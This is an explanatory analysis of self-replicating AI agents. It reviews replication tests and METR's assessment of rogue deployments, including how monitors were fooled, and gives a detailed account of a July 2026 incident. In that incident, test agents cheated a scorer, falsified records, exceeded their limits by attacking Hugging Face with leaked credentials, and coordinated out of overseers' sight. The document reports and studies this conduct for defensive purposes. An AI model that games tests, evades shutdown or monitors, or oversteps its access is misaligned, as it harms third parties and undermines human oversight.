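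Newport at first wrongly described the "swarm" as the usual arrangement in which one agent hands parts of its work to helpers. After reading METR's report, he added a correction on 1 September saying that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of separate agents. That made their cooperation more surprising, though he noted that the model had reportedly been trained to cooperate. One reader also disputed the comparison with a game of telephone, because the agents had devised a few technical goals and pursued them persistently.

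Three simple explanations remain after these corrections, and they lead to different expectations about removal.

Summerfield and colleagues considered a capable but obedient model much less worrying than one with its own aims: "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do." But that reassurance depends on who gives the orders. If a criminal told obedient copies to survive any takedown, they would try to, and the police might not be able to tell whether the copies were following orders or pursuing their own aims. Copies that obeyed anyone might also obey the police, much as the PlugX malware deleted itself when its new controllers sent the right command. Obedient copies could therefore resemble either a worm or an operator.

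Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence at home. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting character from one scenario. But an agent with a command line takes real actions in its role, so one playing a fugitive may copy itself to another server. Its behaviour should be easier to change than a real fugitive's, because a different prompt could give it a different role.

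Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that persisted at a test far beyond what the researchers intended. The blog Astral Codex Ten called the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of a system pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. A reader of Newport's post quoted OpenAI's description of the main model as trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

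Over-persistence is the simple explanation that comes closest to strategy. An over-persistent agent treats a shutdown as an obstacle if its task is unfinished, and might go to great lengths to avoid it. Once it finishes or gives up, it has no more reason to stay running. A population of such agents might resist removal for a while and then stop on its own, unless the task had no natural end, such as "make copies of yourself" or "earn money".

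Many people reply that the behaviour is dangerous whatever its inner cause. Recorded Future, a security company that saw no evidence of human-like intent in the July incident, wrote that an agent "does not need malicious intent to cause harm". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a mundane cause makes an incident harmless, but it is compatible with all three versions of the simpler explanation. It also doesn't help defenders choose between the worm plan and the operator plan. To choose, they need to know what the copies will do next, and the cause matters to the extent that it helps predict this.

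### Does talk of an adversary misdirect defence?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broad version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They see AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep control of. They classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, as a "speculative risk". This means the true risk may be zero, and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty.

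Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. They want the main defences to be "downstream" of the model, at the points an attacker has to get through. For example, they favour filters, safer browsers and staff training against fraudulent emails, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. They expect such defences to protect against misaligned AI too.

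The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disputes this objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues against setting speculative risks aside and says that controlling AI systems is not enough if their goals are wrong.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on the organisation that deploys a system. They expect it to try the system on unimportant work first, and to shut down and redesign any system that behaves badly. The July incident fits this only partly. OpenAI did start on a redesign, and the plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes stronger network security, monitoring of the models' reasoning, and more work on alignment. But the failure had already harmed another company while the models were still in testing. A rogue AI population would lack this safeguard because it has no responsible organisation to shut it down. Downstream defences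 would still help, since a patched machine keeps out a copy whatever the copy is trying to do.

Security writers drew similar practical lessons from July. One at Bitdefender said the point was OpenAI's failure to isolate its test system, not an AI "going rogue". The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats what happened as an accident. Recorded Future recommended separating networks, limiting each agent's permissions and requiring approval for consequential actions. All these measures would also make it harder for a strategic agent to escape.

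The year's experiments with self-copying AI met with similar scepticism. When Guan and colleagues announced their AI worm in June, Trevor Horwitz, TrustNet's security chief, said such worms were not a new category of risk. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, he argued that spreading would be harder on real networks because they are messy and contain security tools. He thought attackers were more likely in the near term to use AI to improve individual steps such as phishing. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security advised against buying products advertised as protection from AI malware, because "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation".

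A month earlier, the AI safety group Palisade Research had reported that models could copy themselves across a chain of deliberately vulnerable machines. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, compared test environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, and expected much less frightening results on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Jeff Watkins, a consultant, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving a large model's files across a monitored network would attract attention.

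These experts are right that the experiments reveal little about how likely models are to replicate unprompted, because the researchers told the models to replicate and chose the machines. But the criticism doesn't show that a capable AI worm would behave like an older one. WannaCry couldn't plan, and if an AI worm can plan how to evade defenders as well as how to make its next break-in, "worm" is a misleading name for it.

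At least one expert who urged calm also doubted that existing defences would be enough. 张's *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes Wang Liejun, a security expert at the company QiAnXin. In October he saw very little chance of AI worms spreading for now, but considered them a real long-term danger. He warned that tools that look for known malware signatures would work poorly against programs whose behaviour keeps changing. He wanted defenders to look instead for suspicious patterns, such as a household device that keeps scanning the network or downloads a very large model file.

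AI worms are not a minor problem just because the experts worry more about human criminals. In 2025, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters. When they were asked to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. In this scenario people use AI to build the exploits, so the forecast doesn't depend on an AI system having aims of its own.

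Ordinary security already includes preparing for an adversary, as the Emotet takedown showed. The alarm over July's events also did not distract companies from basic defences. Within days, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open tools for protecting software and agents, although Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* considered it mostly a lobbying effort.

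Treating escaped copies as an adversary can still do harm. Defenders have to coordinate quietly to surprise a watchful opponent, and the infection keeps spreading while they do. Against a worm, it is usually better to publish the flaw and tell everyone to patch immediately. If investigators wrongly treated escaped copies as an operator, they might spend weeks preparing a simultaneous raid on machines that their owners could have cleaned on the first day. The sceptics are right to ask for evidence before accepting that delay, but precautions that take little effort, such as not announcing the time of a seizure, need much less evidence.

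### What would justify the adversary framing

One of Newport's readers defended talk of goals and beliefs because it yields testable predictions. The reader suggested that the July agents would not have done many of the things they did if they had not "believed" that the scorer would examine how they got their answers. Researchers could check this by running the same test with and without signs of such a scorer, and they would not need to decide whether the agents really have beliefs.

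A similar experiment could test how copies respond to removal. Researchers would run copies of an agent on an isolated network and give them an ordinary job, with no instruction to survive or spread. They would occasionally switch off a few machines. The logs would sometimes show a failing disk and sometimes staff searching for the agent, but the copies would lose the same machines either way. If the remaining copies moved or hid more often after signs of a search, they would be adapting to a defender.

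Further variations could help distinguish copies that are trying to stay running from copies that are role-playing or over-persistent. The researchers could make moving useless in some runs, much as Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether an action would work. Copies that moved anyway, despite clear signs that it was useless, would look more like they were role-playing as fugitives than trying to stay running. If copies stopped resisting once their job was finished, over-persistence would be the better explanation. And if a plain order to stop worked on most of them, defenders would have a much easier option than a raid.

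Defenders in a real outbreak could remove the copies on one network and watch whether those on another changed their behaviour. They would have to confirm that the same running copies had changed, rather than one variant giving way to another as with WannaCry, and that no person was sending updates. A single well-timed change could be luck. If copies on untouched networks repeatedly dropped whatever method the defenders had just learned to detect, the defenders would have good reason to stop publishing their findings and to plan the rest of the removal as they would against a gang.

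## Capability: what replication tests have shown

Researchers began testing in 2023 whether AI agents could copy themselves. The first agents struggled to sign up for web hosting. By June 2026 an experimental worm running on an open-weight model was breaking into most of the machines on a test network and installing itself there. But in almost all of these tests nobody was trying to stop the agents, so the results are much better evidence of how agents adapt to a target than of how they adapt to a defender.

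### Early tests on machines the agents could already use

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) its name in their 2023 report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked in the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. An AI system is capable of ARA, in their definition, to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

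- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime
- turn its money or other assets into extra computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another

The list does not include a model stealing its own weights from its developer, because the team wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had already leaked the weights.

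The team built three agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks. It considered even the hardest of these easier than surviving in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent had to use a fraudulent email to obtain the university password of a student who had agreed to this. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing login page and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. Another had to make sure its harness would restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it ran a command that would have shut the agent down if the real harness had been on that machine.

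When a model refused a task on ethical grounds, the researchers rewrote the refusal and let the model continue, because they were measuring capability. Most later tests have also measured capability, by telling the agent to replicate.

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models could replicate themselves, a capability that many AI safety statements treat as a red line. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the machine it was already using, and counted a trial as a success if a second, separate system was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten. The agents did not have to break into anything, but some still failed in basic ways. In three trials the Llama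 agent never worked out how to replicate; for instance, it could start a dummy server and treat that as the copy's model. In one failed trial, an agent shut down its own model because it suspected a technical conflict.

The group's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), tested 32 models ten times each and added a second machine. The prompt contained the credentials for that machine. The agent then had to move its files across, install any missing software, and start both the model and the harness. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 70% of its trials, and a 14-billion-parameter one, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. (Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the weights.) Models with better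 scores on a general benchmark tended to replicate more often.

Pan and colleagues also tested one of the Qwen models in a few harder situations. When the second machine's disk was too full, the agent deleted files there to make room. When the researchers told it to prevent anyone from killing its process, it set up a supervisor, an ordinary utility that restarts a program whenever it stops. The supervisor restarted the agent after the researchers killed it.

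The researchers describe this as avoiding shutdown, and the agent did avoid the one shutdown they attempted. It had prepared this single defence in advance, on instruction. Any program can run under a supervisor that restarts it, and the restart itself needed no intelligence. The researchers did not then remove the supervisor to see what the agent would do next.

*RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in April 2025, splits replication into parts and tests them separately. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining model weights, getting a copy to run on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines afterwards. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. The best of the seven models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine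 when the institute used only the hardest versions of the tasks.

The scores are more generous than they look. The measure, called pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model completes a task with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10,

so it reaches 50% with a p of only about 7%. This is a reasonable measure for something that can keep trying, such as renting a server. It is much too generous for steps where a first failure alerts somebody.

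Models did well with clear interfaces, such as cloud providers' websites. They failed completely at a simulated identity check that required a fake identity card and a matching selfie, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The persistence tasks included building software to control a network of machines, but the specification was fixed and no opponent was looking for the network.

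The institute tested the parts of replication separately and acknowledged the limits of this approach. A model that fails at a necessary part probably can't replicate in the wild, but one that passes every part may still fail at the whole because errors multiply. If each of eight steps works 90% of the time, all eight work together only 43% of the time. According to a later paper by Palisade Research, the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

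### Breaking in and copying in one run

Palisade Research tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent one prompt. The agent then had to break into a named web server, find login details there, and install a model and harness on the machine, all without human help. A run succeeded if the new copy of the model answered requests. The targets were easy because each had a single security flaw of a common type, stored its login details where an intruder could find them, and had graphics processors (GPUs) powerful enough to run the model.

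The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
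| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The most quoted result, the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months, reflects better installation rather than better hacking. Opus 4 already took full control of the target every time, but it usually failed to move the weights across or get the model running. Installation is routine but fiddly work that companies want their coding agents to do well, so replication ability may keep rising as a side effect of ordinary product development.

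Air and colleagues had the Claude models install Qwen3.5-122B rather than copy themselves, because Claude's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 installed the same model in 33% of its runs, while the earlier GPT-5 never succeeded. The Qwen models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B left a working copy only 19% of the time, so a population that began with one of the stronger models installing it would have a capable founder and weaker descendants. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched GPT-5.4's success rate while running on a single data-centre GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

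Some of these success rates are much lower if refusals count as failures. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, which lowers their rates to 7% and 15%, while Opus 4.6 still reaches 72%. A model that often refuses to attack the next machine would replicate poorly. But refusals offer little protection when a model's weights are open, because anyone can remove its safety training by training it further. Qwen also refused inconsistently, and describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation could prevent a refusal.

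In the best-known demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues started it once, on the Canadian machine. It broke into the next machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and launched the copy, which then attacked the next machine. Each of the three targets had a different type of security flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working.

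The researchers had laid out the route in advance. On every machine, the name "target-1" pointed to the next victim, so no copy had to search for one. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The copies had identical weights and each stage had a different target, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse.

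Whether such a population could grow depends on how many attempts a copy makes before someone removes it. If one attempt in three succeeds, as for Qwen3.6-27B, each copy has to make more than three attempts on average for the population to grow. At a 19% success rate, it has to make more than five. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, so time would hardly be a constraint. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding machines that are reachable from the internet, have suitable GPUs and are easy enough to break into, though their experiment did not test this.

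### An AI worm loose on a test network

The worm that Guan and colleagues announced in June 2026 had to find its own targets. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and smart devices. They released one agent on the network, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. The agent had no advance information about the network's layout or the machines' weaknesses.

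On average, the worm correctly identified a weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and placed a running copy on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations. Only 44% of individual break-in attempts succeeded, but the copies could keep returning to a difficult machine until one got in. Two-thirds of the failed attempts were due to errors in the attack code, even though the agent had usually found the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique.

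This is good evidence that the worm can adapt to its target. WannaCry could use only the flaw its programmers had chosen, while this worm had to deal with outdated software, weak passwords and careless settings on several operating systems. The researchers also added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and gave the worm access to public advisories about them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For the two newest Linux flaws, a single document with public instructions for exploiting them was enough. The worm was following instructions, as many human attackers do, but it could do so before most organisations had installed the patch.

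Much of the worm's ability came from its harness. The model was an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, and it handled installation badly on its own. Guan and colleagues therefore wrote tools that packaged the worm and launched each copy, and the model stepped in when something went wrong. With these tools, 88% of the machines the worm controlled ended up running a copy. The harness also included a rule that forced the model to drop an attack after repeated failures, because without it the model persisted with approaches that could not work.

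An escaped agent would have such a harness only if someone had built one for it. The Palisade experiments suggest this matters less than it would have a year earlier, because they used general-purpose coding harnesses that anyone can download. But Palisade told the agent in its prompt what to attack and what to do afterwards.

The 33-machine result has two other limits. To run many trials at once, the researchers ran the worm's model on a shared pool of GPUs, so the main experiment did not test whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm was also slow. It took a week to reach about 20 adjacent, vulnerable machines, whereas WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands within days. Its spread was roughly linear at first, then levelled off as only difficult machines remained.

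Tests since then have mostly explored smaller systems. Zhou and Freeman report that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones can replicate from start to finish in simplified tests designed with cheap devices in mind. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) studies much smaller models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Instead of copying its weights file, each model writes out a program that trains its offspring from scratch, and the test is whether the offspring can write out the same program. The paper contrasts this with an agent that copies its own weights, which replicates but does not evolve because the copy is perfect. Similarly, the third copy in Palisade's chain was no more skilled than the first. An escaped population could become more capable only through something other than exact copying, such as a better harness or a newer model.

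### Who was defending?

Nobody was defending the target machines in either of the 2026 experiments. The Palisade targets had no intrusion detection, no application firewall and no limit on repeated requests. Guan and colleagues describe their victim as a passive observer. Its machines kept ordinary logs but had no antivirus or active defence software, and no staff read the logs and acted on them. The researchers also deliberately left out features that would hide the worm.

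Both papers still claim that the copies would resist removal. Air and colleagues argue that copies would be hard to catch because each run moved the weights and set up the software a little differently, and because large model files are common at AI companies. Guan and colleagues write that disabling some of the infected machines would not neutralise their worm, because the surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines. Both claims are plausible given the designs, but nobody cleaned a machine during the experiment. If the owner of a cleaned machine had also fixed the weakness that let the worm in, the worm would have needed to find another weakness to reinfect it.

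On several occasions, after failing to break in or replicate, the worm rewrote its own code, which is striking for malware. In some cases it did this to get past security controls on the machine it occupied. But those controls did not change in response, so getting past them was like working around a missing piece of software.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats the Toronto experiment as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. It adds that defenders can still block the worm's routes by dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and patching. These are the standard measures against older worms, but defenders have to apply them much more widely against a worm with many ways in.

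*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the closest thing to a test with an opponent. An agent provided a service from a cluster, a group of machines on which management software decides how many instances of each service to run. The researchers told the agent to keep the service available, warned it that the cluster might cut back existing services, and told it to respond if the number of instances fell. An automated process then kept reducing that number.

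Starting more instances, the obvious response, fails because the process removes them again. A lasting solution was to set up the service again as a separate deployment, which the process was not targeting. An agent that finds this solution has noticed that its first attempt isn't working and has changed its plan because of what the process does.

Of 21 model set-ups, 14 never moved to a new deployment in any run. Several of these could replicate. Mistral Small launched extra instances in every run and Qwen2.5 72B in 80% of them, but both added the instances to the deployment that the process was shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had the highest success rate, at 70%. With extended reasoning it succeeded in 40% of runs, as did the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per set-up, so small differences between models mean little.

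Unlike the other tests, this experiment distinguishes replicating from replicating sensibly. But it is a limited simulation of a takedown. The prompt announced the threat, the opponent was a script, and one good move was enough to win because the script did not follow the service to its new location, whereas an investigator would have. The models tested are also old, and later ones may well do better.

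### METR's judgement on the best agents inside companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether stronger agents could start and sustain a rogue deployment of the kind Cotra later warned about. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

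METR based this judgement on evidence that included benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, past incidents and the companies' own information. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, particularly where progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating what an adversary would do. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

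METR also tested the defences directly by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but was able to plan in private. If the monitors had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have raised the alarm almost immediately. The most advanced models still needed to reason in written language on hard tasks, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

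Some of this would not apply to escaped copies. A company that investigates its own agents can read their reasoning, owns the computers they run on and can turn them off. Police chasing copies on rented or hijacked machines in a dozen countries would have none of these advantages. METR's finding therefore does not show that a determined search would eliminate escaped copies.

The weaknesses in stealth and in modelling adversaries are different, because escaped copies would still have them. The best models at four leading companies had these weaknesses in early 2026, and the open-weight models that could copy their own weights elsewhere were generally weaker. But only two months after METR's report, the agents in the July incident at OpenAI planned around a check that they expected the scorer to make. How quickly these weaknesses are disappearing now matters more than how large they were in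 February.

### Replication in company safety policies

As these abilities improved, two leading companies gave them less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which model abilities require stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, its original version listed autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, the company's third safety level. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

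Pan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treated self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. Version 2 of the framework, in 2025, moved replication from the tracked abilities to a research category, so replication no longer delays a release.

There is a reasonable case for this. Sceptics pointed out in 2024 that replication is an early warning, not the danger itself. The ability to install software on a server is also hard to separate from the work that customers pay for. A rule restricting every model with that ability would now restrict most good coding agents.

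But the changes leave a gap, since an early warning is useful only if it leads to action. Neither policy covers the open-weight models that replicated in these tests, and a developer who restricts a closed model cannot control them. For closed models, a company would now learn little from testing copying alone. It would learn more from testing whether copies can survive a search, which neither of these older thresholds required.

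### The ability that separates an operator from a worm

Whether a rogue AI population could exist depends on whether AIs can break into computers and copy themselves. Worms do both, so these abilities don't determine how the population would respond to removal. The steep improvements in the Palisade table therefore bring an escaped population closer without making it more likely to behave like Emotet's gang.

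Of the four abilities in the 2023 definition of ARA, noticing that a strategy has failed and adopting another matters most to whether escaped copies would behave like a worm or like a criminal operator. Copies would need to do this against people, and failures that people cause are harder to diagnose than technical ones. A missing software package produces an error message and stays missing, but a defender may leave no message, or let a copy run for a week to see where it connects. To respond as Emotet's operators did, a copy would have to infer from scattered losses that someone was causing them, guess what that person would do next, and prepare for it in advance.

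On the evidence so far, the small models that can spread are poor at recognizing when an approach is failing. The Toronto worm needed a rule in its harness to make it abandon a hopeless attack, and most of the models in the Shanghai test kept making copies while a process deleted them. A population of such models would still behave much like a worm, though it could be very hard to clean up because it could find so many ways into machines. The best closed models are closer to a criminal operator, but they would first have to copy their weights out of their developers' systems and find machines large enough to run them.

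In the missing experiment, researchers would put a security team on the Toronto network, tell the worm to survive, and let the team patch, isolate and deceive as it would on a real network. As a control, they would run a second worm that was equally good at breaking in but followed a fixed rule after losing a machine. If the team took about as long to clear both worms, the model's planning would be adding little, and defenders could prepare for a worm with an unusually large set of exploits. If the planning worm lasted for weeks after the other was gone, defenders would need something closer to the operation against Emotet.

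## Coordination between copies

If one copy works out how defenders are finding it, it can save itself, but the others remain exposed unless they hear what it learned or work it out themselves. Emotet's operators could still talk to one another after the police seized their servers. Escaped AI copies might be unable to communicate, or they might be organised well enough to divide the work of rebuilding.

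### Four levels of coordination

Copies of an AI system could coordinate at any of four levels:

- **No contact:** each copy acts only on what it finds for itself.
- **Similar action:** the copies exchange nothing, but they respond to a new situation in the same way because they reason alike.
- **Shared information:** copies pass on what they have learned, and each decides what to do with it.
- **Division of labour:** copies take on different parts of a common plan.

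WannaCry's copies had no contact with each other. They all stopped when they reached the same domain, but only because a programmer had given them the same check. They could not have worked out a shared response to a new problem. A botnet's machines can divide labour, but a person outside the botnet does the planning. When the owner loses the command server, the machines immediately lose contact with each other, as PlugX's did. The members of Emotet's gang also divided labour, but they could make new plans themselves and still had partners to turn to after the raid.

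A person can also do the planning for AI agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the hacking group GTG-1002, which Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The group used Anthropic's model Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces, then had other Claude agents carry them out. GTG-1002 was a criminal operator with new tools, and arresting its members would presumably end the coordination. By contrast, the agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face organised themselves.

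### How the July agents organised themselves

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board.

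OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of text that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw does not give an attacker enough access.

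Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Many explored the store where all the agents downloaded software packages, and found traces of other agents' downloads. On 8 July one agent realised it could create folders in the store and use the folder names as messages. It posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

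At first the agents mostly shared information. Within an hour of the first message, one suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Fooling that check was a bigger project, and they began to divide up the work.

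The agent that did most to organise the others arrived about ten hours after the first message. It happened to have the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder handed over its notes. The new agent reasoned that it should delegate, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Its share fell from about a fifth on the first day to about a twentieth by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

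Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could watch the scorer work. Several therefore left behind scripts that would report to the board after their runs ended. A faulty script could ruin the agent's score, and the agent would never see what its script had found. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One recruit eventually sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, which an agent working alone could hardly have learned.

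The recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to run a test that would almost certainly make its own task unwinnable, then tried to delay the test. A recruiter told it that the result would help hundreds of agents and added, "please honor commit". The first agent's reasoning suggests that it then ran the test.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort to understand the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it discovered how to make a Hugging Face server release private files. A second agent reproduced the attack and shared the instructions, and within hours hundreds of agents had dropped other work to join in. That afternoon an agent ran its own programs on Hugging Face's servers. Coordinators then assigned agents to different "lanes" of the attack. About 700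 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during the attack.

Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found such cases in about 7% of the transcripts, but all of them were small tests.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

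The July agents clearly shared information, and they divided labour to some extent, though how much is less clear. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. (An agent could have several reasons.) Most of the 700 agents that attacked the company in a single day seem to have read about the same discovery and drawn the same conclusion from it, rather than followed an order.

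### Where the coordination broke down

The agents' largest project was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have had full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night. The mistake spread partly through the board. The founder left notes telling its successor that the scorer was strict, and the successor organised hundreds of agents around that belief. The project also failed, since by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the check they imagined.

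They also interfered with one another's work. To manage shared files, they adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO, which sometimes worked well. When a file that one agent was looking after disappeared, a teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The first agent later thanked it. But another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. A third found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

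Agents were also posting under one another's names by mistake. On 13 July at least 19 of them started using cryptographic signatures, which prove that a message comes from the holder of a particular secret key. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents' environments sometimes restarted without warning and wiped out recent work. The agents had to infer the cause from scattered losses, as escaped copies would during a takedown. They were good at reporting the losses. One agent volunteered to provoke a restart and never came back, and within about ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. Another built a system that posted a regular signal to the board, so the others would know its environment had restarted if the signal stopped. Escaped copies could use the same method to notice that someone was switching them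 off.

They were much worse at explaining the restarts. They blamed a shortage of memory until they had seen too many counterexamples. Then some thought the restarts followed a regular schedule and persuaded others to hurry their plans to be ready for a wave of restarts that never came.

When Hugging Face shut the agents out, the agents faced people who were deliberately trying to stop them. Wijk and colleagues quote or paraphrase the reasoning of three agents that lost access. One noted that its access key had expired and another guessed that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance, and both decided to wait. The third told the board that its key no longer worked. All three treated their removal as a technical fault, and none concluded that a defender had noticed them, which fits the worm prediction. However, three agents are too few to judge the whole group by, and the main coordinators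 had already gone.

An AI analysis ranked eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. This does not establish that losing the leaders broke up the group, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. The leaders were also replaceable. On 13 July a different agent was coordinating work, and agents gained administrator control of the package store. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the signatures too.

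Those later agents existed because OpenAI had launched them. The July agents worked within budgets that OpenAI had set, and most of their communication went through a single service that OpenAI could replace, so they had not escaped as a self-sustaining population.

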